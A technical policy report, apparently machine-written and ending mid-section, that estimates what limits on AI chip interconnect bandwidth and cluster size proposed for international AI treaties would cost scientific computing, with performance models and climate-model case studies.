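# What limits on chip networks and cluster size would cost science, AI services and cloud computing

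## What limits on chip networks and cluster size have been proposed, and what are they for?

Limits on chip networks and cluster size would restrict how many AI chips an operator may link closely, or how fast separate groups of chips may exchange data. Most current proposals date from 2024 or later and come from AI governance researchers, who want the limits as one of several tools for international agreements on AI. If a state broke such an agreement by training a prohibited model, small or weakly linked clusters would slow the training and give other states more time to respond.

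Limiting fast links is difficult because AI training is not the only work that needs them. Climate models, physics codes and nuclear weapons simulations run on very similar machines, and companies use the same hardware to serve chatbots. The chip maker AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* lists high-performance computing alongside AI among the workloads that need high interconnect throughput. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question how regulators could restrict networking equipment without harming its other users. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth thresholds would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate supercomputing.

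### How accelerators form a cluster

Accelerators are chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Both AI and scientific simulation use them. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison. It has 80 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory and performs about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at half precision, the 16-bit number format common in AI. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same computing capacity as one H100.

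Bandwidth is the amount of data a link between accelerators carries per second, and latency is the time the smallest message takes to arrive. Manufacturers usually quote the bandwidth of the fastest links in gigabytes per second with both directions added together, but that of ordinary networks in gigabits per second in one direction. Converting the first kind of figure to the second means halving it and multiplying by eight.

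A node is one server, usually with four or eight accelerators. Nvidia rates the NVLink connections inside an H100 node at 900 GB per second for each accelerator, or 3,600 Gbit/s each way. The Blackwell generation doubled that. Accelerators that share links this fast form a scale-up domain. In H100 systems, the domain is a single eight-chip server. Nvidia's NVL72 extends it to a rack of 72 chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384.

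Beyond the scale-up domain, a scale-out network of InfiniBand or Ethernet connects nodes and racks into a cluster. H100 servers typically have one 400 Gbit/s port per accelerator, which is about nine times slower than the link inside the node (own arithmetic: 3,600 ÷ 400). Newer Nvidia systems have 800 Gbit/s per accelerator. Large science machines often have less. The American supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan, for example, have 200 Gbit/s per accelerator.

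Frontier training has used large clusters because it requires so much arithmetic. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade, and that a typical frontier developer has over 100,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 about 3,200 years (own arithmetic, assuming 8-bit precision and half of peak speed).

The links have to be fast because the chips must exchange data often. In the most common arrangement, many copies of a model each process different training data and compute a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. The copies then average their gradients before the next step. For a model of 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, each copy's gradient is 200 GB per step. Sending it once takes 4 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s (own arithmetic, ignoring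 compression and the spreading of traffic over many ports). Models too large for one accelerator's memory also have to be split across several, which then swap intermediate results many times within each step. Engineers want the scale-up domain for this traffic.

Network limits rely on the fact that inference, the running of a finished model, sends much less data to the outside world than training, since text takes up little data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference, so chips on low-bandwidth cables could serve models but could not train them effectively. This gap may not last, as start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according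 to Ansari.

### Breakout time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control. For Scher and colleagues it means an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it, and breakout time runs from the start of the attempt to its success. Nobody can estimate that end point with any confidence. A narrower definition is more workable: breakout time is the time a party would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to assemble and use prohibited training capacity. Roughly,

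$$T_{\text{breakout}} = T_{\text{assembly}} + \frac{C}{N \cdot p \cdot u}$$

where $C$ is the arithmetic the run needs, $N$ the number of accelerators, $p$ the peak speed of each and $u$ the fraction of that speed the run achieves. A cap on cluster size lowers $N$. Slower links lower $u$, because chips sit idle while they wait for data. Either kind of limit can also lengthen assembly, since the violator has to undo it first.

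Scher and colleagues calculate the second term for 16 H100s at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Such a cluster needs 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. The table below applies their assumptions to other cluster sizes (own arithmetic) and covers three FLOP totals at which treaty proposals would ban a run.

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
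|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 128 H100s | 3 months | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

The bottom row is too favourable to the large cluster, which would not sustain 50 percent utilisation on such a short run, but the spread is wide enough that this hardly matters.

How much the assembly term adds depends on how the limit works. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes two ways to enforce one. The first is to restrict a facility's infrastructure, which is quick to introduce and needs no new hardware but relies on the integrity of the site and on continuing oversight. The second is to build the limit into the chip or its firmware. A state that expels the inspectors can presumably undo an infrastructure restriction as fast as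 it can obtain and install switches and cables, but to get around a limit in the chip it would have to defeat the chip's security or find other chips.

Scher and colleagues consider dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, which would make breakout times much longer because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't recommend it because it would also end the permitted uses of AI. A network limit is an intermediate option that keeps the chips in use and only makes it harder to combine them into a training cluster.

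Breakout times may also shrink during an agreement that everyone obeys. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) models AI pauses in which both sides' AI capabilities stay frozen while their stock of computing hardware keeps growing. The visible gap between the rivals stays constant, but the capacity each could use for a breakout increases. If the model is right, a network limit that holds becomes more valuable each year because it applies to more chips.

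### Export rules and the Fixed Set

US export controls restricted chips partly by interconnect speed in October 2022, before researchers proposed such a limit for treaties. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 for the Chinese market with the speed of its NVLink interconnect cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. In 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the criterion, which, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, had proved too easy to game. The January 2026 rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) sorts chips by processing performance and memory bandwidth instead.

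President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties on cloud providers with clusters above 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s of networking (Ansari). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Existing export controls also restrict the use of chips in supercomputers above certain thresholds, though IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that Chinese firms have very likely breached these controls.

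According to Ansari, the Commerce Department also raised the idea of limiting chips to less than 1 GB per second when they communicate outside a pre-authorised group, or pod. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed a mechanism of this kind, called the Fixed Set, to define chips safe enough to exempt from export licensing. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also applies the idea to export control, suggesting that states could sell network-limited chips to countries that are not allowed to buy normal ones.

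In the Fixed Set that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe, the manufacturer would assemble accelerators into a pod and authorise each chip to connect at high bandwidth only to the others in it. A hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that holds cryptographic keys, would confirm which chips belong to the pod. The chips would check for altered firmware or added chips and stop working if they found any. Traffic between the pod and the outside would pass only through a severely restricted link, so that an owner of many pods could not usefully combine them.

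The same paper also describes a more flexible design, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and can exchange data with only a limited number of chips. A regulator can raise or lower that limit depending on what the owner is permitted to do. This flexibility could matter a lot to a supercomputing centre, which could be licensed for a higher cap but could not get an exception to a Fixed Set that was already built.

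Neither design exists as a product. Operators of large clusters regularly replace failed accelerators, which is difficult if pod membership is meant to be permanent. It is also unclear which component should enforce the limits, because a switch or network card can detect only its immediate neighbours, not the whole cluster. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and external limits on cluster size as feasible in the near term. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that fixed sets will remain useful for long as distributed training improves, and would adopt them only alongside measures that track total computation.

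### Pods for inference

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the RAND idea for a different purpose, which is to let one government check, without seeing any code, that another's known data centres are not carrying out a large training run. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links, but its connection to the outside has enough bandwidth only for inference tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), not for training gradients. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors.

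A pod of this size could still do some training that a treaty might prohibit. According to the table above, 128 H100s working alone reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, and newer accelerators would take less time. Isolating the pods is a barrier to runs that need thousands of chips. If the treaty set a low training threshold, inspectors would still need a way to know what happens inside each pod.

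### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty text, by Scher and colleagues, comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Published in November 2025, it is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23.

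To make these thresholds enforceable, the draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or accelerator memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same physical location;
- the bandwidth between their servers, summed over all connections, exceeds 25 Gbit/s;
- they are networked to perform workloads together.

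Two sites that cooperate on one job over a 10 Gbit/s line form a single cluster, so slow links are not exempt. The draft's examples of covered clusters include three eight-accelerator H100 servers in one building, one NVL72 rack and "every supercomputer".

The limit of 16 is a compromise. A group of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own one by accident, and it is too slow to reach the banned threshold in a practical time. A lower limit would make undeclared clusters harder to find. According to the draft, clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already expected to be hard to find, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 25 Gbit/s limit is slower than AI interconnects but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre (MIRI, *Catching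 illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). The ports of one eight-accelerator H100 server add up to 128 times as much (own arithmetic: 8 × 400 ÷ 25).

The original definition counted only computing capacity. In April 2026, after a study of training spread over many small sites, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the total for 16 H100s. In the study's simulations, this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. It also affects lawful owners, because recent accelerators have more memory than the H100, so fewer of them fit under the limit.

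The draft allows clusters above the threshold of 16, but their owners must register them, keep them in declared facilities and accept monitoring, which at first means inspectors with continuing physical access. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. The text expressly permits research in fields such as climate modelling and drug discovery, and it allows lighter arrangements for sites that are sensitive for national security.

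Article VII would also let the coalition's technical body restrict bandwidth, latency, processing speed or numerical precision in declared facilities where this helps distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. If verification cannot give enough assurance, the hardware would have to be powered off. A supercomputing centre under this agreement would normally keep its network and full speed, but would risk losing either. A ban on clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would be much harsher than anything in the agreement.

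### Thresholds in other treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for verifying them. Five would restrict bandwidth or latency, and four set compute thresholds. In the last column below, I converted rates of computation into H100s, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second each.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware regulated above |
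|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2023) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s |

The last two proposals set hard ceilings on computing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Across the proposals, the size of a forbidden training run differs by a factor of a thousand, and the size of a cluster that needs oversight differs by a factor of about sixty. MIRI's numbers are the strictest in every column, so a use of computing that could continue under a limit based on them could probably continue under the others.

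### Three test limits

Estimating what science and industry would lose requires limits with exact numbers. This report uses three limits, two adapted from published proposals and one devised here.

The *16-H100 cap* bans clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory and limits bandwidth between clusters to 25 Gbit/s. All three numbers come from the MIRI draft, but the ban on larger clusters does not, so losses under this limit are those of a harsher rule than MIRI has proposed.

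*Isolated pods* are groups of 128 accelerators that communicate at full speed internally but at only 1 Mbit/s in each direction with anything outside. The design is Scher and Thiergart's, with 1 Mbit/s in place of their "very low external bandwidth". At that rate, sending the 200 GB gradient from the earlier example once would take more than 18 days (own arithmetic). The size limit is set in accelerators, not H100-equivalents, so pods grow more powerful with each generation of chips.

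No proposal includes the *tenfold bandwidth cut*. It reduces scale-out bandwidth from 200 Gbit/s per accelerator, the figure for Frontier and El Capitan, to 20 Gbit/s, but allows clusters of any size and leaves links within the scale-up domain unchanged. The other two limits both shrink the machine and slow its outside links, so this one isolates the effect of slower links. It is also the mildest of the three and probably the weakest obstacle to a breakout, because 20 Gbit/s is 2.5 GB/s, compared with the 1 GB/s that the Commerce Department considered for traffic between pods.

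## How is the loss from a slower or smaller network estimated?

The loss from slower links is estimated from how long a single message takes, how many messages a program sends, and how much of the total message time the program spends waiting. The loss from a smaller cluster depends mostly on how efficiently the program used the larger one.

### The cost of one message

The simplest model adds a fixed delay to a transfer time:

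$$T = \alpha + \frac{m}{B}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the latency, $m$ is the message size in bytes, and $B$ is the bandwidth. Engineers call this the Hockney model, and *SpCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPUs, still uses it to compare designs.

With a latency of 5 microseconds (µs) and Frontier's bandwidth of 200 Gbit/s (25 GB per second), a 1-kilobyte message takes 5.04 µs, nearly all of it latency, and a 100-megabyte message takes 4 milliseconds, nearly all of it transfer. After the tenfold bandwidth cut, the small message takes 5.4 µs and the large one 40 milliseconds (own arithmetic). A bandwidth limit therefore has very little effect on a program that sends only small messages.

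Culler, Karp and colleagues (1996), in *LogP*, refined the fixed delay. Their model has four parameters: the latency $L$ of the network itself, the overhead $o$ during which a processor is busy sending or receiving, the minimum gap $g$ between messages, and the number of processors $P$. A small message takes $L + 2o$. The distinction matters because a processor can do other work during $L$ but not during $o$. A later version, LogGP, adds a time per byte, $G$, for long messages:

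$$T = L + 2o + (m-1)\,G$$

On GPU machines, overhead is a large part of the total message time. *Co-Design and Evaluation of a CPU-Free MPI GPU Communication Abstraction and Implementation* (Bridges, White and colleagues, 2026) puts the network time of a 16 KB message at 5 to 10 µs, and the extra time for launching work on the GPU and synchronising it with the CPU at 2 to 4 µs. Faster or slower cables don't change that extra time.

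### Collective operations

In a collective operation, every chip of a group takes part. The most common is the allreduce, which sums a value over all chips and gives each of them the result. In the ring version, each chip passes pieces of the data to its neighbour until they have gone round twice. In recursive doubling, chips exchange data in pairs, then between pairs of pairs, and so on. *SHORTCUT* (2025) gives the cost of each for $N$ chips:

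$$T_{\text{ring}} = 2(N-1)\,\alpha + 2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,\frac{m}{B}$$

$$T_{\text{doubling}} = 2\log_2(N)\,\alpha + 2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,\frac{m}{B}$$

The bandwidth term is the same in both algorithms and hardly changes as chips are added. The latency term grows with the number of chips, and it grows much faster for the ring. With 1,024 chips and 5 µs per step, latency alone adds about 10 milliseconds in a ring and 0.1 milliseconds with doubling (own arithmetic). Communication libraries therefore choose the algorithm by message size, as Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp describe in *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*.

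Simulations often sum a single number over the whole machine, for example to check whether an equation solver has converged. Latency determines how long this takes, so the tenfold bandwidth cut would leave the time almost unchanged. But the allreduce of the 200 GB gradient from the earlier training example would go from 16 to 160 seconds (own arithmetic, assuming one 200 Gbit/s port per chip before the cut).

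Growing latency also means that adding chips eventually makes a language model answer more slowly. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) derives a number of GPUs beyond which this happens, however much the operator is willing to spend.

### Halo exchange and the surface-to-volume rule

Most simulations of physical space divide it into blocks of cells, one block per chip. Advancing a cell by one time step requires the values in the neighbouring cells, and at the edge of a block some of those are on another chip. The chips therefore swap the boundary layers of their blocks before each step. This swap, called a halo exchange, is the main network traffic in climate models and lattice QCD.

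A cube with $n$ cells a side contains $n^3$ cells and has six faces of $n^2$ cells each. The amount of data to exchange, relative to the amount of work, is

$$\frac{6n^2}{n^3} = \frac{6}{n}$$

This surface share is 6 percent for a block 100 cells on a side and 30 percent for a block 20 cells on a side. The share doubles if each step needs a layer two cells deep.

Weak scaling uses more chips for a proportionally larger problem, so $n$ and the surface share stay the same. Strong scaling uses more chips to finish the same problem sooner, which shrinks the blocks. With eight times as many chips, each block has half the side length and twice the surface share, but the latency of each exchange does not shrink. As chips are added under strong scaling, a program therefore spends a growing share of its time communicating, and latency accounts for a growing share of that time.

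### From communication share to slowdown

Suppose a program spends a fraction $f$ of its time on communication, and this part becomes $k$ times slower. The rest of the run takes as long as before, so the new run time, relative to the old one, is

$$(1-f) + kf = 1 + f(k-1)$$

With $f$ = 10 percent and $k$ = 10, the run takes 1.9 times as long.

This estimate assumes that the chips stop computing while they communicate. Many programs overlap the two, and with perfect overlap a step takes only as long as the longer of them. A step with 90 milliseconds of computation and 10 of communication then takes 90 milliseconds. If communication becomes ten times slower, both it and the whole step take 100 milliseconds, which is a loss of 11 percent, compared with 90 percent without overlap. If communication becomes only nine times slower, the step still takes 90 milliseconds and there is no loss.

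A small test in *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis* measured both cases on real hardware. A message took 52 µs and a computation took 104 µs. They took 176 µs when run one after the other, somewhat more than their sum of 156 µs, and 115 µs when overlapped, somewhat more than the computation alone.

A performance profile can understate $f$ if it counts only the time a program spent waiting and leaves out transfers that overlapped with computation. For example, a 100-millisecond step might include 10 milliseconds of waiting and 40 milliseconds of transfers hidden behind computation. For a network ten times slower, the formula gives a slowdown of 1.9. But the step would take five times as long, because the waiting would grow to 100 milliseconds and the hidden transfers to 400, far more than the computation can cover (own arithmetic).

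The tenfold bandwidth cut slows data transfer but doesn't change latency, so $f$ should include only the transfer time on the scale-out network. The table below shows the effect for a cube of 800 cells a side, divided among more and more chips. The illustrative inputs are 0.5 nanoseconds of computation per cell, 40 bytes per boundary cell, and six messages per step with 10 µs of latency each. The messages are sent one after another, and every message crosses the scale-out network (all own arithmetic).

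| Chips | Cells per side on each chip | Time per step at 200 Gbit/s | Share spent communicating | Slowdown at 20 Gbit/s, no overlap | Slowdown at 20 Gbit/s, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 4.4 ms | 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 100 | 0.66 ms | 24% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 4,096 | 50 | 0.15 ms | 57% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 32,768 | 25 | 0.07 ms | 89% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The slowdown first rises with the number of chips and then falls, because at the largest scale most of the communication is latency. Putting the full 57 percent into the formula would give a slowdown of 6.2 instead of 2.5. The last column shows that overlap protects a program only while there is enough computation to run during the communication. On 4,096 chips the overlapped version is still faster in absolute terms, but it loses more from the cut because it started with less idle time.

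### Fewer chips

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes the gain from adding chips. If a fraction $s$ of a program's work can't be divided, the speed-up on $N$ chips is

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

and can never exceed $1/s$. It also gives the loss from taking chips away. A program that divides perfectly runs 64 times slower on 16 chips than on 1,024. If 1 percent of its work is indivisible, it runs only 6.6 times slower, because it was wasting most of the larger machine (own arithmetic).

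Communication grows with the number of chips, so real programs rarely have one fixed $s$, and a measured scaling curve is better than the formula. Bridges and colleagues measured such a curve on Frontier for a halo-exchange benchmark with very little computation per cell, counting each half of a dual GPU as one processor. With standard communication software, a 30 GB problem ran 485 times faster on 4,096 processors than on one. A 2 GB problem never ran more than 50 times faster, however many processors they used.

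These figures imply a time per step of about 180 µs for the large problem and 120 µs for the small one (own arithmetic). The small problem is one-fifteenth the size but took only a third less time per step, as expected if latency and overhead set a minimum step time for both.

If the 30 GB problem scales almost perfectly up to 16 processors, it would run about 30 times slower on 16 processors than on 4,096. But the 4,096 processors, split into 256 groups of 16, could run 256 such problems at once and complete about eight times as many per day as they would working together on one at a time (own arithmetic). A cap on cluster size can therefore greatly delay each result while the chips' total output rises. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the scientists have many separate problems or one urgent one.

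### Runs that don't fit, and runs that finish too late

A slowdown factor can't measure the loss when a simulation is too large to start. A simulation has to keep its whole state in memory, and the 16-H100 cap allows 1,280 GB. At 1,000 bytes per cell, that is enough for a cube of about 1,090 cells a side. An isolated pod of 128 H100s has eight times the memory and could hold a cube of about 2,170 cells a side, which is twice the resolution (own arithmetic). The tenfold bandwidth cut doesn't limit simulation size in this way, because it permits clusters of any size.

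Researchers whose model is too large could keep part of it in slower CPU memory or on disk, and the loss would again be a slowdown, possibly a severe one. Otherwise they would have to use a coarser grid, which would change the question they can answer.

Other runs are worthless after a deadline. A forecast for tomorrow that normally takes three hours is still useful if it takes 1.9 times as long. If it takes ten times as long, it is ready after 30 hours, when the day it was meant to predict has already begun. *LLAMP* (Shen, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) lists weather forecasting and molecular dynamics among the fields where time to solution is crucial. A delayed operational forecast loses either almost none or almost all of its value, while a month-long research run that takes two months loses part of its value.

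Planners of AI training runs make a similar separation. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) first discard every configuration that needs more memory than the chips have, then calculate how much training the rest can do in a fixed number of days.

### Tests with added latency

The best test of these models is to make a real network worse and time real programs on it. Shen and colleagues did this by adding latency on a Swiss cluster of 188 CPU nodes. Their software held each incoming message for a chosen time before passing it to the program, without delaying the sender or the messages behind it. They ran seven scientific codes ten times at each setting and compared the results with predictions.

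The predictions came from a recording of each program's messages and computations. In such a recording one can follow every chain of steps that depend on each other, and the longest chain sets the run time:

$$T = \max_i\,(a_i L + C_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the number of messages in chain $i$ and $C_i$ the time for everything else in it. While latency is low, the longest chain consists mostly of computation and the run time stays flat. Past a threshold, a chain with many messages becomes the longest, and the run time climbs. This is the overlap rule from above, applied to a whole program. The predictions were generally within 2 percent of the measured times.

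Latency tolerance differed enormously between codes. MILC, which simulates quarks and gluons, began to slow down at about 20 µs of latency. ICON, a weather and climate model that several European weather services use, tolerated more than 650 µs in one configuration. Strong scaling substantially reduced the tolerance of both codes. Under weak scaling, two benchmarks, LULESH and HPCG, kept roughly the same tolerance as the number of nodes grew, as the surface-to-volume rule predicts.

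ICON's 650 µs is a poor guide to modern climate computing because the test used a coarse grid, with 160 km between points, and old CPUs. GPUs would finish the computation sooner, leaving less time to hide a delay. The same study predicts much lower tolerance at larger scale. On 256 nodes of another Swiss machine, ICON using the ring allreduce could absorb only 11.4 µs before slowing by 5 percent. With recursive doubling, it could absorb about four times as much.

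### Tests with less bandwidth

Direct bandwidth tests on scientific codes are harder to find, but *HARP* (2025) reports one for AI training across two linked groups of GPUs. The researchers reduced the connection's bandwidth from 10 to 3 Gbit/s. Training software that could not overlap communication with computation slowed roughly in proportion to the lost bandwidth. The HARP software, which was designed for overlap, kept a steady pace until bandwidth fell to about 3 Gbit/s. These results match the two versions of the slowdown estimate, one for software without overlap and one for software with it.

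*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) extended the LLAMP method to AI programs on up to 4,096 GPUs. This required separating scale-up from scale-out traffic. The original method treated all links alike and, in a test on 64 GPUs, estimated almost four times too many latency-sensitive messages. With the correction, predictions for the largest training run were within 10 percent of the hardware measurement.

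They then varied the bandwidth in the model from 10 to 1,600 Gbit/s. Training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 128 GPUs slowed sharply below 200 Gbit/s and sped up little above 800. Bandwidth had hardly any effect on the training of Grok-1, xAI's 314-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 GPUs, because computation took up most of the run time. But raising the latency from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened each Grok-1 training step from about 11 to 31 seconds. Two recordings are too few to generalise from, but they show that a bandwidth limit may slow one large training run severely and hardly affect another.

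In Bonato and colleagues' model, cutting bandwidth from that system's 200 Gbit/s baseline to 20 Gbit/s can make Llama's training step at most ten times as long, because each byte takes ten times as long and nothing else changes. The slowdown they report, nearly 30 times, therefore needs correcting. They also found that going from 200 to 100 Gbit/s roughly doubles the time, which suggests that the slowdown at 20 Gbit/s is close to ten times.

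For scientific computing, the indirect evidence suggests that many programs need less bandwidth than their networks provide. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) cites studies in which applications rarely saturated the network, which is why some supercomputers have fewer links in the upper levels than full bandwidth would require. But spare capacity can run out suddenly. In *Simulation-based Optimization and Sensibility Analysis of MPI Applications* (2021), researchers simulated a matrix computation on 256 nodes and switched off the top-level switches one at a time. Losing one of the four made no visible difference, but losing two or three could slow the program dramatically. The tenfold cut is much larger than any of the cuts in that simulation.

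### Where the estimates fail

All these formulas assume a network without congestion. The formula for message time in *Collective Communication* holds only "in the absence of network conflicts". When many messages compete for a link, they queue, and the delay can be far larger than the rated latency. Bonato and colleagues collected measurements from six systems. On the Swiss supercomputer Alps, latency rose from 3.6 µs at best to 6.5 µs at worst. On Italy's Leonardo, it rose from 1.9 to 132 µs, and bandwidth fell by almost half. A network that runs at 15 percent of its capacity has few queues, but after a tenfold cut in capacity the same traffic would exceed what the network can carry. Estimates that ignore congestion are therefore likely to be too low, and the error should be largest for severe cuts.

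A network may deliver less than its advertised bandwidth. According to *Noise in the Clouds* (2022), Amazon and Google both sold cloud servers with 100 Gbit/s networking, but a single connection reached only 50 Gbit/s on Amazon's and 30 Gbit/s on Google's. A treaty that specified a rated speed would affect two machines differently if one had never reached its rating.

Average link use can understate the loss from a slower network when traffic comes in bursts. Suppose a simulation uses its links at full speed for 5 percent of the time and leaves them idle for the rest. Its average use is 5 percent, which is less than the 10 percent of capacity left after a tenfold cut. The run would still take 1.45 times as long if the chips wait during each burst (own arithmetic from the slowdown formula).

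Load imbalance causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the loss. When one chip has more work than the others, the rest wait for it at the next collective operation, and a profile may record the wait as communication. Changing the link speed would not change this wait. If 6 of the 10 percentage points in the earlier example were such waiting, the slowdown would be 1.36 instead of 1.9 (own arithmetic).

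None of the formulas covers data entering or leaving the cluster, a serious omission for isolated pods. At 1 Mbit/s, moving one terabyte of results out of a pod takes 93 days (own arithmetic). Even jobs that never exchange data with each other need input. *Modeling Distributed Computing Infrastructures for HEP Applications* (2024) simulated particle-physics jobs at a site whose outside connection had been slowed to a tenth of its earlier speed. It found that the jobs spent most of their time waiting for data unless about 70 percent of it was already stored locally.

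Finally, programmers respond to slow networks by rewriting software. Bridges and colleagues raised the best speed-up of their 30 GB benchmark from 485 to 622 on the same machine by taking the CPU out of the communication path. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) describes a similar change to the molecular dynamics code GROMACS. Some programs adapt without any rewriting. When Shen and colleagues added latency to NAMD, another molecular dynamics code, it rescheduled its work to compensate. An estimate based on today's software therefore probably overstates the loss a few years into an agreement, at least for codes with active developers. The same holds for AI training, where HARP kept a steady pace on a throttled link. Results like that would weaken a network limit.

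## What would global climate and weather models lose?

Global weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into columns of cells and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. In the CMIP6 generation of climate models, neighbouring columns are typically 50 to 100 km apart (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*). A thunderstorm is much narrower than that, so these models use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the average effect of all the storms in a cell from the conditions there.

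A model with a grid spacing below about 5 km can calculate much of the rising air in a storm directly from the equations of motion. This matters most for clouds, which reflect sunlight and trap heat. Hoefler, Calotoiu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* that predictions of the warming from a doubling of CO2 range from 2 to 5°C, mainly because models represent clouds differently. A 1 km grid won't remove all of this uncertainty, because simulating smaller clouds requires a spacing of hundreds of metres or less.

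### Time steps and messages

Finer grids also need shorter time steps. The usual kind of solver becomes unstable if a sound wave can cross more than about one cell in a step. The weather and climate model ICON uses 10-second steps at 1.25 km and divides each into five substeps to compute the motion of the air. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of columns and doubles the number of steps, so the work grows eightfold, or up to sixteenfold by Hoefler and colleagues' estimate. At the eightfold rate, going from 100 km to 1.25 km multiplies the work by about half a million (80³, own arithmetic).

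Chips must exchange halo data at every substep, and also when the model moves moisture and other substances with the wind. Most of the remaining physics, such as radiation, needs no data from neighbouring columns. Hoefler and colleagues found that the airflow solver accounts for 62 percent of ICON's traffic and the transport of substances for 23 percent.

Ocean models can use longer time steps because the ocean changes more slowly than the atmosphere, but part of the calculation needs global communication. To calculate the fast waves on the sea surface, ICON solves one system of equations for the whole ocean, spread over all processors, with very little computation between messages. Sea ice calculations also need many exchanges, each so small that latency matters more than bandwidth. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), which describes a GPU version of another ocean model, reports 120 rounds of ice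 calculations per time step, with a halo exchange in each round.

### The kilometre-scale runs

In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran ICON at 1.25 km with atmosphere, land, vegetation, ocean, sea ice and the carbon cycle. The atmosphere had 336 million columns of 90 levels each. They used Nvidia's GH200 superchips, which each combine a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation and have a 200 Gbit/s network connection. The atmosphere and land ran on the GPUs, and the ocean ran on the CPUs, which would otherwise have been mostly idle. The ocean and atmosphere exchanged energy, water and carbon every ten simulated minutes.

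Storing the model's state takes 8 TiB (8.8 TB). The smallest number of superchips that could hold the model on JUPITER, a German supercomputer, was 2,048. With that many, one day of computing simulated 32.7 days of climate. With 20,480, it simulated 145.7 days. Klocke and colleagues say that studies of year-to-year variation start to become practical at about 30 simulated days per day of computing, and simulations of several decades at about 300.

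These speeds come from benchmarks that simulated only three hours, which took little more than a minute on the largest configuration (own arithmetic). The researchers excluded start-up time and wrote no output until the end, but they expect output to have little effect on speed in longer runs.

Three other models have run at similar scales. SCREAM comes from E3SM, a US Department of Energy modelling project, and NICAM comes from Japan. *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese model that has produced forecasts twice a day since 2021, with a spacing of 2.5 km over China and about 6 km on average worldwide. To compare speeds at different spacings, the last column below uses Klocke and colleagues' rule, which multiplies each speed by (1.25 km / the model's spacing)³. The SD3 value there is this report's own calculation.

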